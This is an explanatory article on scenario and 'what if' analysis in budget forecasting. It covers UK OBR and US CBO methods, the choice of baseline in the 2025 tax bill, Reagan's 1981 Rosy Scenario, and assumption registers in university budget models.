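# Scenario and "what if" analysis in budget forecasting

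## What a budget forecast is, and what a scenario adds

A budget forecast estimates how much money a government, university or other public body will collect and spend over a coming period, and the resulting surplus or deficit. Budget staff can't know next year's wages, prices, student numbers or laws in advance, so they make assumptions about them and calculate the budget from those. Scenario analysis, or "what if" analysis, repeats the calculation with different assumptions, for example to estimate the deficit if interest rates rose, or if a recession cut tax receipts and raised welfare spending at the same time. Budget offices publish these alternatives beside their main figures to show how far the result depends on the assumptions, and to help the people who set taxes, spending and reserves prepare for outcomes other than the central one.

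### From last year's receipts to next year's balance

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that produces the UK government's official forecasts, estimated that income tax would raise £329 billion in 2025-26, more than a quarter of all receipts. The method for carrying that line forward appears in OBR's *Income tax*, a guide for outside readers. Most employees pay through PAYE (pay-as-you-earn), under which the employer deducts the tax from wages. Staff at HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, start from PAYE receipts in the last full year. They then need a *driver*, a quantity from which they can calculate the budget line, and here the driver is the total of wages and salaries. The OBR supplies its forecast of that total, split into growth from more people in work and growth from higher pay. The split matters because a new employee usually brings a new tax-free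 allowance along with the new wage, whereas someone already earning more than the allowance pays tax on every pound of a rise. The calculation is roughly this:

Next year's receipts = last year's receipts + (average tax rate × extra wages from new jobs) + (marginal tax rate × extra wages from higher pay) + effect of policy changes

The average rate is total receipts divided by total wages, and the marginal rate is the tax on an extra pound of pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wages total £1,000 billion and the tax on them £180 billion, so the average rate is 18 per cent, and that the marginal rate is 30 per cent. If new jobs, taxed at the average rate, add £10 billion to wages and higher pay, taxed at the marginal rate, adds £30 billion, receipts rise by £1.8 billion plus £9 billion, to £190.8 billion. Wages grow by 4 per cent and tax by 6 per cent. If instead jobs add £30 billion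 and higher pay £10 billion, wages still grow by 4 per cent, but receipts reach only £188.4 billion. A forecaster can therefore get total wages right and still get the tax wrong. Something like this happened in the OBR's early years, when employment grew faster than it had expected, pay grew more slowly, and PAYE receipts were well below its first forecasts.

Other lines have other drivers. To forecast stamp duty, the tax on buying property, the OBR has to forecast the number of property sales, according to the Institute for Government. For large US benefit programmes, the drivers are enrolment and average cost per person, according to *Baseline Budget Projections*, a seminar by two directors at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which serves the US Congress (Gullo and McClelland, 2021). Staff then total the revenue and spending lines and subtract spending from revenue. For 2026, CBO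 (2026) projected federal revenues of 17.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and spending of 23.3 per cent, which leaves a deficit of 5.8 per cent, or $1.9 trillion. One spending line, interest on the debt, depends on the balance, since a larger deficit means more borrowing and more interest in later years.

The balance is usually a small difference between two very large totals, so it is the hardest number in the budget to get right. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts that UK receipts and spending will each exceed £1.5 trillion by the end of its five-year period. A 1 per cent error in receipts alone would be about £15 billion. That is also the *margin*, often called headroom, by which the OBR expected the government to meet its main target, a surplus of revenue over day-to-day spending in 2029-30.

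A *conditioning assumption* is an input from outside the office that the forecaster takes as given, such as market prices or stated government policy. For its October 2026 economic forecast, the OBR used oil and gas prices from financial markets, averaged over the ten working days to 19 August. On those prices, oil would fall from a peak of $95 a barrel to just above $70 by late 2028. Market prices had risen again by the time the OBR finished the document.

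### Who makes the projections, and for which decisions

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to have its own budget figures, separate from the executive branch's. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes regular budget projections that cover ten years and long-term projections that cover thirty. The ten-year projections assume that current tax and spending laws generally stay in place. (Current-policy projections, which also extend measures due to expire, are a common alternative.) CBO does not try to predict how Congress will change the law, so its projections serve as a yardstick for proposed legislation. It publishes about a thousand cost estimates for such legislation a year, and describes the projections as the benchmark for deciding whether a bill triggers budget enforcement procedures.

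The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), set up in 2010, publishes a five-year forecast twice a year. Its main legal duty is to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances, which includes judging whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal targets. Some weeks before the Budget, the Chancellor, the finance minister, sees a version of the forecast without any new measures. The Chancellor can then choose policies "knowing what they need to do to meet or miss" the targets, as the OBR's *Forecast methodology* puts it, so the forecast informs the decisions as well as reporting on them.

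US states forecast less far ahead. Thirty states budget every year and twenty mainly every two years, according to the *Fiscal Survey of States* (2026) by the National Association of State Budget Officers (NASBO). The Tax Policy Center reported that in 2015 the average state forecast revenue for two to three years beyond the budget cycle, though Alaska went as far as ten. Income and sales taxes make up nearly three-quarters of the general fund revenue in governors' proposals for fiscal 2027, so a state forecast depends heavily on wages and consumer spending. Most states are legally required to close a deficit, and a wrong forecast can force cuts within months. When the pandemic arrived in fiscal 2020, 35 states collected less than they had first estimated and 19 cut budgets they had already passed, according to *State Fiscal Futures*, a presentation by NASBO's director (Kerns, 2026).

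Some states also look further ahead with long-term assessments, which project revenue and spending at least three years out, or recession stress tests. These analyses address questions such as whether a state that cuts taxes now can still meet its commitments in five or ten years, an example from the research organisation Pew Charitable Trusts. Roughly half the states had published neither type of analysis since 2018, according to Pew's *As Risks Grow, More States Analyze Fiscal Outlooks* (2025).

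Tuition is the largest source of funding for teaching at most universities. Salaries and utilities hardly change in the short run, so a fall in enrolment worsens the balance by almost the full amount of the lost tuition. Shkurti, in *Budgeting Strategically*, an essay that draws on experience at Ohio State University, recommends financial plans of three or five years but observes that few universities make them for their operating budgets, and that most of those that do don't share them widely.

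### Seven terms, one line of tuition income

Suppose a university has 10,000 students who pay an average of $10,000 in tuition. Its board has adopted a fee schedule that raises the average to $10,300 next year, when tuition must cover $101 million in costs. The table illustrates the basic terms using the tuition line of this budget. All the numbers are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Next year's tuition income |
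|---|---|---|
| Projection | A calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, whether or not anyone expects them to | 10,000 students × $10,300 = $103 million |
| Baseline | The central projection, from which the office measures policy changes and alternative assumptions | The $103 million becomes the reference point; freezing fees would cost $3 million against it |
| Forecast | A statement of what the forecaster expects to happen | The board often trims planned rises, so the finance director expects $10,200 a head: $102 million |
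| Sensitivity analysis | Changing one assumption, holding the others fixed, to see how far the result moves | 5 per cent fewer students at the same fee: $97.85 million, down $5.15 million |
| Scenario | A set of assumptions changed together because they could plausibly occur together | A recession brings 5 per cent fewer students and more financial aid, so the average fee stays at $10,000: $95 million, down $8 million |
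| Stress test | A severe scenario used to check whether reserves or plans would hold | 15 per cent fewer students at $10,000: $85 million, which is $16 million short of costs; a $25 million reserve would cover one such year but not two |
| Fan chart | A chart showing probability bands around a central forecast | Past errors suggest an 80 per cent chance of between $98 million and $106 million |

The fee freeze shows why an office may want a baseline that differs from its forecast. If the office measured the freeze against the $102 million that the finance director expects, the freeze would appear to cost only $2 million. But that figure would depend on a guess about how the board will vote, and the board is the body asking what the freeze would cost.

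In the recession row, the main thing the scenario adds to a sensitivity analysis is the judgement that a recession would reduce enrolment and the fee at the same time. This is a judgement about how the world works, and someone has to make it and defend it. The scenario also corrects the arithmetic, though the correction is trivial here. Taken separately, the fall in enrolment costs $5.15 million and the lower fee $3 million. Together they cost $8 million, slightly less than the sum, because the 500 missing students would not have received the extra aid.

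Unlike a scenario, a fan chart gives probabilities but not causes. In its October 2026 outlook the OBR put a one-in-five chance on UK inflation exceeding 4½ per cent in 2027, against a central figure of 3½ per cent. It based this only on the size of its past errors, so the chart doesn't reflect whether the present is more uncertain than usual. The same outlook includes a sensitivity estimate, in which a one per cent change in interest rates moves debt interest by £16 billion. It also has two scenarios for energy prices. A higher and more sustained peak could add £17 billion to borrowing in 2027-28, and a lower path could reduce it by £12 billion. A finance minister can use the scenarios to decide what to watch, but they don't include probabilities. The OBR's *Using stochastic simulations to produce fan charts* distinguishes the three tools in the same way, and the table's wording follows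 it closely.

In practice, budget offices use the word "forecast" more loosely. Gullo and McClelland wrote that CBO's baseline "is not a forecast of future budgetary outcomes", since those depend on what Congress does next. Yet the baseline rests on what CBO calls its economic forecast, and CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. The OBR calls its central figures a forecast without qualification, and aims for an even chance of the result falling on either side, according to its *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts*. But its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) explains that the figures assume stated government policy and no new shocks, and adds that later policy changes are "the rule rather than the exception". By the definitions in the table, both offices publish a forecast of the economy joined to a projection of policy, so the OBR's even chance holds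 only if the government keeps to its stated policy. The OBR also uses "scenario" loosely. It now judges its five-year accuracy for 2024-25 by a central scenario from July 2020, while noting that this was not an official forecast at the time.

A budget still needs a single figure under any of the alternatives. A state "cannot be balanced to a range estimate", according to *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, a Volcker Alliance paper on state forecasting during the pandemic, and the same is true of a university or a ministry with a legal spending limit. The range can change which figure the budget uses and how much money is held in reserve in case that figure is wrong. The paper suggests that a state with volatile taxes and an empty reserve might budget on a revenue figure it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching, while a state with steady revenue and ample savings could accept an even chance.

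### Budget scenarios and scenario planning

*Scenario planning* has a similar name to scenario analysis, but it is the wider management practice of thinking through several possible futures, often as narratives, before choosing a strategy. It grew out of American military planning after the Second World War, and large companies, most famously the oil company Shell, took it up around 1970. A typical exercise produces two or three stories about the world a decade or more ahead, each with its own politics, technology and markets, and with early signs that it is coming true. Managers then ask whether their plans would work in each. Many practitioners say the main benefit is the discussion, and would not consider the exercise a failure if none of the stories came true.

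A budget scenario changes a few assumptions in an existing model and keeps the same budget lines. It produces an amount of money that a reader can compare with the baseline and later with the *outturn*, the recorded result.

Scenario planning and budget forecasting overlap, since planning teams and budget offices can both combine stories with numbers. Shkurti holds that a university's multi-year financial plan exists to help people understand how their options affect future finances, not to predict an outcome. That is also a scenario planner's aim, here pursued in a spreadsheet. The terminology blurs the distinction further, as the Volcker Alliance uses "scenario planning" for the numerical ranges that some states calculate from historical trends.

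Budget scenarios and narrative scenarios share a name, so people can mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. If an experiment found that executives who wrote narratives about the future considered more options afterwards, that would be a reason to write narratives. It would be little evidence that a legislator who reads a high-interest-rate column in a budget document goes on to set a better reserve. Similarly, a poor match between budget scenarios and actual results is weak evidence against narrative scenarios, which do not aim at accuracy. Each practice should be judged on its own record, by how people build the scenarios, whether stating the assumptions openly prevents readers from misunderstanding the results, and what the practice has achieved.

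## The baseline and the policy it assumes

A baseline is itself a "what if" projection. CBO's baseline assumes that current tax and spending laws will generally stay the same, which is very unlikely because Congress passes new ones every year. On that assumption, CBO (2026) projected in February that federal debt would rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 120 per cent in 2036, above the 1946 record of 106 per cent. Projected deficits for 2027 to 2036 total $24.4 trillion, according to *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (CRFB, 2026), a summary by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits.

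### Current law, with exceptions

CBO is required to assume current law, under rules that its director, Swagel (2025), traced in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* to the budget acts of 1974 and 1985. But the office has to choose the date at which to freeze the law. The February 2026 budget projections cover laws in force on 14 January, but the economic forecast beneath them uses trade policy as of 20 November 2025. The date matters most for tariffs, which a president can raise or lower without a vote. CBO estimated that the recent tariff increases would reduce deficits by $3.0 trillion over 2026 to 2035.

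The rules also depart from current law in places. Social Security, the federal pension system, draws on a trust fund that CBO expects to run out in 2032. By law, benefits would then have to fall to match incoming revenue, an average cut of 28 per cent, but CBO's baseline assumes that full benefits continue. If the baseline followed the law here, debt in 2036 would be lower by 8.1 per cent of GDP, CRFB reported, which would bring it down from 120 per cent to about 112.

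Discretionary funding is the money that Congress votes each year for defence, research and the running of departments. Because no law sets this funding for later years, CBO carries the latest amounts forward with inflation. Inflation is slower than growth in nominal GDP, so discretionary spending shrinks as a share of the economy throughout the projection. CBO's usual alternatives are a freeze in dollar terms and growth in line with GDP. Suppose that funding starts at $1,000 billion, inflation is 2 per cent a year and nominal GDP grows by 4 per cent a year. Over ten years, keeping pace with GDP would cost $1.3 trillion more than the baseline, excluding interest, and a freeze would save $1.2 trillion. CBO publishes separate rules of thumb for changes in economic assumptions.

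Changing several policy assumptions together can move the result further, even with the same view of the economy. CRFB estimated in February 2026 that debt would reach 131 per cent of GDP in 2036 if the Supreme Court struck down many of the new tariffs and Congress made the temporary parts of the 2025 tax law permanent and revived the expired health insurance subsidies.

### One bill, two costs

In 2025 the choice of baseline became a political dispute. The income tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of the year, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. An extension costs a great deal measured against current law, under which revenue would have risen in 2026, but nothing against a current-policy baseline, which already includes the extension. The chairman of the Senate Budget Committee adjusted the Senate's official baseline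 to include it, and CBO estimated the bill's cost against both baselines.

CBO estimated that the Senate version would cost nearly $3.3 trillion over ten years measured against current law, but save $507.6 billion measured against current policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025). For the law that President Trump signed in July, CBO's estimate of the saving against current policy was $366 billion, according to Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

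| What CBO estimated, 2025–2034 | Against current law | Against current policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill (Bloomberg Government) | Adds $3.3 trillion | Saves $0.5 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| The Senate bill's tax and health title (Swagel) | Adds $3.5 trillion | Saves $0.3 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| Law as enacted (Washington Examiner) | Adds $3.4 trillion | Saves $0.4 trillion | $3.8 trillion |

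The gap is the same in each row because it is essentially the cost of keeping the 2017 tax cuts. Both estimates imply the same revenue, spending and debt after the bill passes, and differ only in the baseline CBO used to measure the change.

The choice of baseline mattered because Republicans used reconciliation, a Senate procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority but limits how far it can add to deficits, especially after the period the budget covers. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, asked CBO whether the tax and health title would add more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over the decade, and whether it would add to them after 2034. Swagel answered that under current law it would do both. He added in a footnote that under the Senate's baseline the title would cut deficits over the decade and not raise them afterwards. Using that baseline, Republicans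 could make the tax cuts permanent with a simple majority.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, argued in a post that critics misled the public "by not assuming the continuance of current tax law" (Daily Caller News Foundation, 2025). His argument has some merit, because hardly anyone expected Congress to let all the tax cuts lapse, which made the current-law baseline a poor forecast of revenue. Under its own rules, CBO already ignores the law where it would cut Social Security, so it is fair to ask why expiring tax cuts should be treated differently.

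CRFB's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* called current law the more appropriate basis, and reached its larger total by adding nearly $700 billion of interest. The argument for current law is that it counts each cost once, when Congress votes for it. The 2017 estimate left out the cost of the years after the tax cuts were due to expire. If the 2025 baseline treats the extension as free, that cost never appears in any estimate, and a future Congress could pass almost any tax cut for a year or two and renew it at no recorded cost.

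The White House was also inconsistent about expiry dates. Its economists assumed that new tax breaks for tips and overtime would end in 2028, as the bill provided, but that the 2017 cuts would continue past the expiry date in their own law. The same Daily Caller News Foundation article cited a Bipartisan Policy Center projection that making such breaks permanent would add $1.5 trillion to deficits. CBO put the cost of making ten temporary provisions permanent at $858 billion, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. A current-policy baseline could be a reasonable guide to what will happen only if it extends everything that Congress usually renews.

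Current law is the better baseline for measuring what a vote costs, but it is a weak forecast when policy changes substantially. Between January 2025 and February 2026, CBO raised its projected deficits for 2026 to 2035 by $1.4 trillion. The tax law added $4.7 trillion, including interest and the law's effects on the economy, and the tariffs subtracted $3.0 trillion.

### Stated policy and market prices in the UK

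In the UK, the baseline assumes the government's stated policy rather than current law. A 2011 act requires the OBR to judge on that basis whether the government will meet its main target, a day-to-day surplus in 2029-30. In October 2026 the OBR forecast that the government would meet the target by £14.5 billion, down from £21.7 billion in November 2025, and estimated the chance of meeting it at a little better than even. The OBR's three-year-ahead forecasts have differed from the outturn by a median of £34 billion, more than twice the October margin.

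The OBR bases its assumptions about interest rates, like those about energy prices, on market expectations instead of its own view. This protects it from accusations of choosing convenient numbers, but makes the forecast depend on which days it uses. The OBR fixed interest rates for its economic forecast in August, but for the budget figures it used market expectations from the five working days to 15 September. By then, investors expected Bank Rate, the Bank of England's main interest rate, to be about a quarter of a percentage point higher on average. The OBR estimates that a one-point rise in interest rates adds £16 billion to debt interest, so a quarter-point rise in all rates would add about £4 billion, more than a quarter of the margin.

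Stated policy can be as uncertain as market prices. Fuel duty, a tax on petrol and diesel, is the standard example. Governments have repeatedly announced that the duty will rise with inflation, then cancelled the rise when it came due. In the November 2025 Budget, the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, extended the freeze on the duty until September 2026 and planned yearly rises from April 2027, according to Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025). The OBR put the cost of the freezes from 2010-11 to 2026-27 at £120 billion.

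The OBR has to include the planned rises in its forecast because they are government policy. In October 2026 it also published the margin without them. If the duty stays frozen in cash terms, the £14.5 billion margin falls to £10.2 billion, so the planned rises account for about 30 per cent of it. The margin against the target for debt as a share of GDP falls by a similar amount, from £24.4 billion to £20.3 billion.

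Keeping the planned tax rises in the central forecast and showing the alternative in an extra line is a good compromise, because it lets readers judge whether the rises will happen. If the OBR dropped the rises because it did not believe in them, it would be predicting politics, and ministers could fairly ask which other promises it disbelieved. But readers who see only the headline margin may not realise that it depends on a tax rise that governments have been postponing for more than a decade.

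### The Rosy Scenario of 1981

Economic assumptions can also make a budget look better than it is, and a famous example is the first budget plan of Ronald Reagan's presidency. The White House's *A Program for Economic Recovery* (February 1981) proposed to cut personal income tax rates by 10 per cent a year for three years, raise defence spending and cut much of the rest of the budget. It estimated that the tax cuts, including those for business, would directly reduce revenue by $54 billion in fiscal 1982 and $222 billion in 1986. It still projected deficits of only $45 billion in 1982 and $23 billion in 1983, then a small surplus in 1984.

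The plan assumed that the economy, after growing by 1.1 per cent in 1981, would grow by 4.2 per cent in 1982 and 5.0 per cent in 1983, while consumer price inflation fell from 11.1 per cent to 4.2 per cent by 1986. The White House conceded that these assumptions "may seem optimistic to some observers" but replied that its policies broke just as sharply with the past. Time's *When the Cheering Died* reported that the Democratic chairman of the House Budget Committee refused to write a budget based on "mirrors and magic".

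Six weeks later CBO's director, Rivlin (1981), gave Congress a second set of projections, which applied CBO's own economic assumptions to the same tax and spending proposals. CBO assumed slower growth, higher inflation and much higher interest rates. The table compares both sets of projections with the outcome, taken from Muris (2000), *Ronald Reagan and the Rise of Large Deficits*, and from a chapter on 1980s budget policy by the economist Poterba. GNP (gross national product) is similar to GDP.

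| | White House, February 1981 | Rivlin (CBO), April 1981 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP growth, 1982 | 4.2% | 2.5% | −1.9% |
| Inflation (GNP prices), 1982 | 8.3% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GNP growth in money terms, 1982 | 12.8% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| Budget balance, fiscal 1982 | −$45 billion | −$67 billion | −$128 billion |
| Budget balance, fiscal 1984 | +$0.5 billion | −$49 billion | −$185 billion |

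The outcomes are not strictly comparable with the forecasts. The White House used a narrower definition of the budget, under which the 1982 deficit was $111 billion. Congress also passed larger tax cuts and smaller spending cuts than Reagan had requested, which explains some of the 1984 gap. Most of the 1982 error came from the recession, which neither forecast included.

Tax receipts depend on the economy's size in money terms, and income tax brackets did not yet rise with inflation. A pay rise that only kept up with prices pushed people into higher brackets, an effect known as bracket creep. The White House estimated that a 10 per cent rise in incomes brought in about 15 per cent more income tax. High inflation therefore improved the projected budget, even though it hurt the country.

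Reynolds, one of the volunteers who prepared the forecast, recalled in *What Really Happened In 1981* that the team's original version had inflation falling to 4.2 per cent in 1983 and 2.6 per cent in 1986, which proved close to the truth. More senior advisers thought so fast a fall implausible and had the figures raised to 7 per cent and 4.9 per cent. By Reynolds's account, the forecast for average real growth stayed the same, and the change relieved David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, because it made future deficits look smaller. Reynolds was defending the side that lost the argument, but the arithmetic supports his point about the deficits. The higher inflation assumption, which did so much to balance the projected budget, was considered cautious at the time.

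About ten years later, in remarks printed after Poterba's chapter, Stockman called Rosy Scenario "the most fabulous forecasting error in human history". By his figures, the administration overestimated GNP over fiscal 1982 to 1986 by $2.1 trillion. The error for 1986 alone was $660 billion, which inflated expected revenue by more than $200 billion. Under the February forecast, the old tax law would have raised 24 per cent of GNP by 1986, and the proposed cuts would have reduced that to 19.5 per cent, about the average of the previous thirty years. With actual GNP, the old law would have raised less than 22 per cent, and after Congress enlarged the tax cuts, revenue was heading for about 17 per cent.

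The 24 per cent was a current-law figure, and it assumed that bracket creep would go unchecked for five years. Yet Congress had cut personal income taxes seven times in the previous two decades, as the White House pointed out. According to Muris, CBO's July 1981 baseline, which left out Reagan's proposals, projected a surplus of $209 billion in 1986. That surplus depended on a tax policy Congress had never followed for long, yet legislators were in effect deciding how to spend it.

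Within months, Congress knew that its budget totals were no longer valid, but it reaffirmed them in December 1981 because it could not agree on the real outlook (Winters 1981, Congressional Research Service). Congress then raised taxes several times. By mid-1984, Stockman recalled, these increases had brought revenue back to 19.5 per cent of GNP, but interest on the new debt had helped to push spending up to 24 per cent.

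### How much an independent forecaster corrects

The usual lesson from 1981 is that governments shouldn't make their own forecasts. An administration that wants a tax cut has a reason to hope for growth that an independent office lacks. Rivlin's figures support part of this argument. CBO's real growth forecast for 1982 was 1.7 percentage points lower than the White House's, and CBO did not project a balanced budget in 1984.

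Muris, a law professor defending Reagan's record, tested how much difference this made. He found that the economic assumptions in the White House's deficit forecast for 1982 caused a $70 billion error. Using figures from the White House budget office, he estimated that the error would have been $61 billion with CBO's assumptions and $56 billion with the average of leading private forecasts. For 1983, using forecasts from early 1982, the errors were $72 billion with the White House's assumptions, $67 billion with CBO's and $74 billion with the private average. Muris concludes that the first Reagan forecast was at most mildly optimistic.

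That is a little generous. The White House forecast 5.0 per cent growth for 1983, nearly double CBO's 2.7, and by 1984 the two offices' projected balances were about $50 billion apart. But Muris is right that independence removed only a small part of the error. By Stockman's count, CBO still overestimated five-year GNP by $1.7 trillion, compared with the administration's $2.1 trillion. CBO expected slower growth but higher inflation, which restored much of the projected revenue under the tax system of the time. Private forecasters with no stake in the budget also missed the recession.

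Independent forecasts are more useful for catching omissions. CBO's *An Analysis of the President's Budgetary Proposals for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) estimated that year's deficit at $131 billion under President George H. W. Bush's proposals, almost $70 billion above the administration's figure. The administration had left out working capital for the agency rescuing failed savings banks, which accounted for a large part of the difference. Economic assumptions accounted for another part. Four months later, CBO's projection for 1991, this time without the President's proposals, had risen to $232 billion, according to a table in Poterba.

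An independent office also can't correct for policy that it has to take as given. In July 1981 CBO's baseline took even its economic assumptions from Congress's budget resolution. The OBR makes its own economic forecast, and reported no pressure from ministers over the October 2026 one. Yet since the pandemic its forecasts have typically shown borrowing falling below 2 per cent of GDP, and in 2025-26 borrowing was still 4.4 per cent. The OBR attributes the gap to economic shocks, weaker growth than it expected, and government decisions to delay planned tax rises or spending restraint. It could in principle have foreseen some of the weak growth, but forecasting the delays was outside its remit because each government's stated policy was to bring borrowing down.

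The delays appear in the forecasts for the main target. In October 2024 and March 2025, the OBR forecast that revenue would first exceed day-to-day spending in 2027-28. It moved that year to 2028-29 in November 2025, and to 2029-30, the last year that meets the target, in October 2026.

The OBR's long-term baseline assumes that the government will turn a deficit before interest of 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2025-26 into a surplus of 1.5 per cent by 2030-31, as planned. On that assumption, debt starts to accelerate onto an unsustainable path in the 2040s. The OBR also calculated that if the deficit before interest were still at its 2025-26 level in 2030-31, debt would start on that path in the early 2030s.

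## Writing assumptions down

Critics could dispute the inflation forecast behind Reagan's 1981 plan, and readers can be sceptical of the UK's planned rises in fuel duty, because the White House and the OBR published those assumptions. In an ordinary budget spreadsheet, an assumption may be harder to find. It can be a number that an analyst typed into a formula three years ago and has since forgotten. Fixing this mostly means deciding where in the model the assumptions go, who is responsible for each one, and when to review it.

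### A base case for one university

Suppose a university has 10,000 students, who pay an average of $12,000 each in net tuition, meaning what remains after the university deducts its own financial aid. The invented budget for next year is:

| Line | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Net tuition | 10,000 students × $12,000 | 120 |
| State grant | | 60 |
| Other income | | 20 |
| **Total income** | | **200** |
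| Pay | | 130 |
| Other costs | | 68 |
| **Total costs** | | **198** |
| **Surplus** | | **2** |

An analyst could produce the first line by typing "=10000*12000" into a cell. But when the registrar revises the enrolment forecast, someone has to find every formula that uses 10,000 for enrolment, including those for catering income and library subscriptions, without changing cells where 10,000 means something else. Any formula they miss will keep using the old forecast without showing an error.

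A safer layout keeps inputs apart from formulas. One sheet lists the drivers, with the 10,000 students entered once, and every formula that needs student numbers refers to that cell. The only numbers typed into formulas are those that nobody will want to change, such as the 12 months in a year. Staff can then test a different enrolment figure by changing one cell, or keep a column of inputs for each scenario and run the same formulas on all of them. The layout also keeps the model consistent. If tuition used 10,200 students and teaching costs used 10,000, the surplus would include fees from 200 students but not the cost of teaching them.

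Separate departments can create the same problem even when no spreadsheet contains an error. Say the admissions office expects 10,200 students and the personnel office expects a pay bill of $133 million. Admissions counts everyone who enrols in September, but the finance office uses the average over the year, after some students have left. Personnel counts every approved post, including 30 vacancies at $100,000 each, but finance counts only the posts it expects to be filled. The budget shows a surplus of $4.4 million with the admissions figure and a deficit of $1 million with the personnel figure. A dean who has seen the first version might ask for new posts while a vice-president who has seen the second is freezing recruitment.

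Unclear definitions cause confusion. In Higher Ed Dive, the consultant Rachel Pauletti described faculty who see enrolment rising and assume that revenue is rising too, although larger tuition discounts may mean the university is collecting less.

An assumption register is a list of every assumption in a projection with its value, source, owner and review date. Many registers also record how confident the owner is. For the invented university it might look like this:

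| Assumption | Value | Source | Owner | Confidence | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, average over the year | 10,000 | September forecast of 10,200, less 200 for withdrawals | Registrar | Medium | October, after the official count |
| Net tuition per student | $12,000 | Approved fees, less planned aid | Financial aid director | Medium | May, when new students accept places |
| State grant | $60m | Governor's proposed budget | Budget director | Low | June, after the legislature votes |
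| Other income | $20m | Average of the last three years | Finance director | Medium | January |
| Pay, filled posts only | $130m | Payroll, plus the agreed rise; excludes $3m of vacancies | Personnel director | High | January |
| Other costs | $68m | Contracts, plus forecast inflation | Purchasing director | Medium | January |

The first row helps settle the argument with admissions because it gives both student numbers and the reason they differ. The pay row does the same for personnel. If admissions still disagrees, the dispute is about something specific, such as whether 200 withdrawals is too few, and the registrar has to justify the figure. The review dates follow events that will bring new information. A grant figure from the governor's proposal is reasonable in March, but it shouldn't still be in the model in July.

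### One set of drivers for everyone

At Indiana University, each campus completes a three-year financial plan, but the central budget office sets many of the drivers. The university's *3-Year Model Guidance* describes a "Parameters" page where campuses can see, but not edit, the drivers behind many of the model's rates of inflation and volume growth. Campuses review the preliminary revenue and expense figures, and explain in writing their assumptions about new students, transfers and retention, and the reasons for changes in income and costs.

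The guidance also tells campuses to show a deficit in the plan if recurring income doesn't cover recurring costs. A campus can close such a gap with reserves in its annual budget, but doing so in a three-year plan would hide the assumptions that the reserves will last and that something will have changed by the time they run out.

Indiana's system covers most of what a register does, though the guidance doesn't call for an owner or a review date for each assumption. The plan's starting enrolment figure, in credit hours (the unit US universities use to measure teaching), comes from an earlier projection and excludes changes that campuses made later, while building the budget. A plan can therefore start from a different enrolment figure than the budget it extends.

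The University of South Carolina divides the work in a similar way. In the tool that University of South Carolina's *Academic Unit Scenario Modeling* explains, the central office estimates the total pool of undergraduate tuition and the total number of students or credit hours. A college enters only the change in its own numbers, and the tool calculates its share:

College's income = (tuition pool ÷ university total) × college's own number

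Even when the central office sets the tuition pool, colleges can make incompatible assumptions about their shares of it. If every college modelled 5 per cent more students while the central totals stayed the same, their shares would add up to 105 per cent of the pool. Each scenario might be reasonable on its own, but they couldn't all come true, so someone in the central office has to add up the shares.

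Without shared figures, staff spend much of their time looking for data. University of South Carolina's *Academic Financial Planning Optimization* (2024) lists eight systems that supplied planning data, some of which appeared to duplicate others. The colleges' financial managers estimated that they spent about 56 hours a month finding, compiling and checking reports on pay costs, and 16 hours analysing and forecasting those costs. The university planned a single gateway to the data, with standard reports. University of Minnesota Duluth's *UMD Multi-Year Financial Model Overview* (2015) outlines the planning for a new multi-year model. The first step was to agree on the model's scope and timeline and on who was responsible for the revenue and expense work, and the next was to agree on a base framework for revenue and for expenses.

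The OBR does the same thing for a whole government. Departments forecast individual taxes and spending programmes, but the OBR sends them all one set of economic determinants, including unemployment, inflation, interest rates and the components of national income. Otherwise the tax authority might forecast receipts for a booming labour market while the welfare department forecast benefits for a weak one, and the total would rest on contradictory assumptions.

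An office has to stop changing its numbers at some point so that everyone uses the same ones. The OBR closed its economic forecast, excluding new policy measures, on 8 September 2026, about seven weeks before publication. After the OBR had finalised the version that included the measures, the Treasury altered two that directly affected the economy. The OBR did not reopen the forecast, and said that including the changes would have made only a small difference. However, its budget figures used newer interest rates than its economic forecast, so the same document contained two values for one driver. The OBR published the dates of both and judged the discrepancies immaterial. This is a reasonable exception to the rule, since a reader who disagrees can see where the two forecasts differ.

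### From modelling languages to spreadsheets

Planners had trouble with incompatible numbers before spreadsheets existed. In the late 1960s, colleges and state agencies across the western United States were each building their own costly and inconsistent information systems, according to NCHEMS's *Our History*. NCHEMS is a higher education research centre that grew out of the attempt to give them shared information. By 1973 there were so many competing computer models of college costs that planners held a conference called "Let's End the Confusion About Simulation Models!", which Morisseau (1973) wrote up for administrators in *Simulation Models in Higher Education*.

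A Stanford University team led by David Hopkins and William Massy produced some of the best-known models. The team defined long-run financial equilibrium as a budget in which income matches spending and both grow at the same rate. Growth rates matter because a balanced budget can be temporary. The invented university has a surplus now, but if its income grew by 3 per cent a year and its costs by 4 per cent, it would be in deficit within two years. *A Model for Planning the Transition to Equilibrium of a University Budget* describes how Stanford solved a set of equations to calculate that cutting its underlying budget by $10.2 million would bring it into equilibrium five years later. The university accepted the target and had made more than 85 per cent of the changes two years later. This is good evidence that administrators acted on the model, but not that the target was right.

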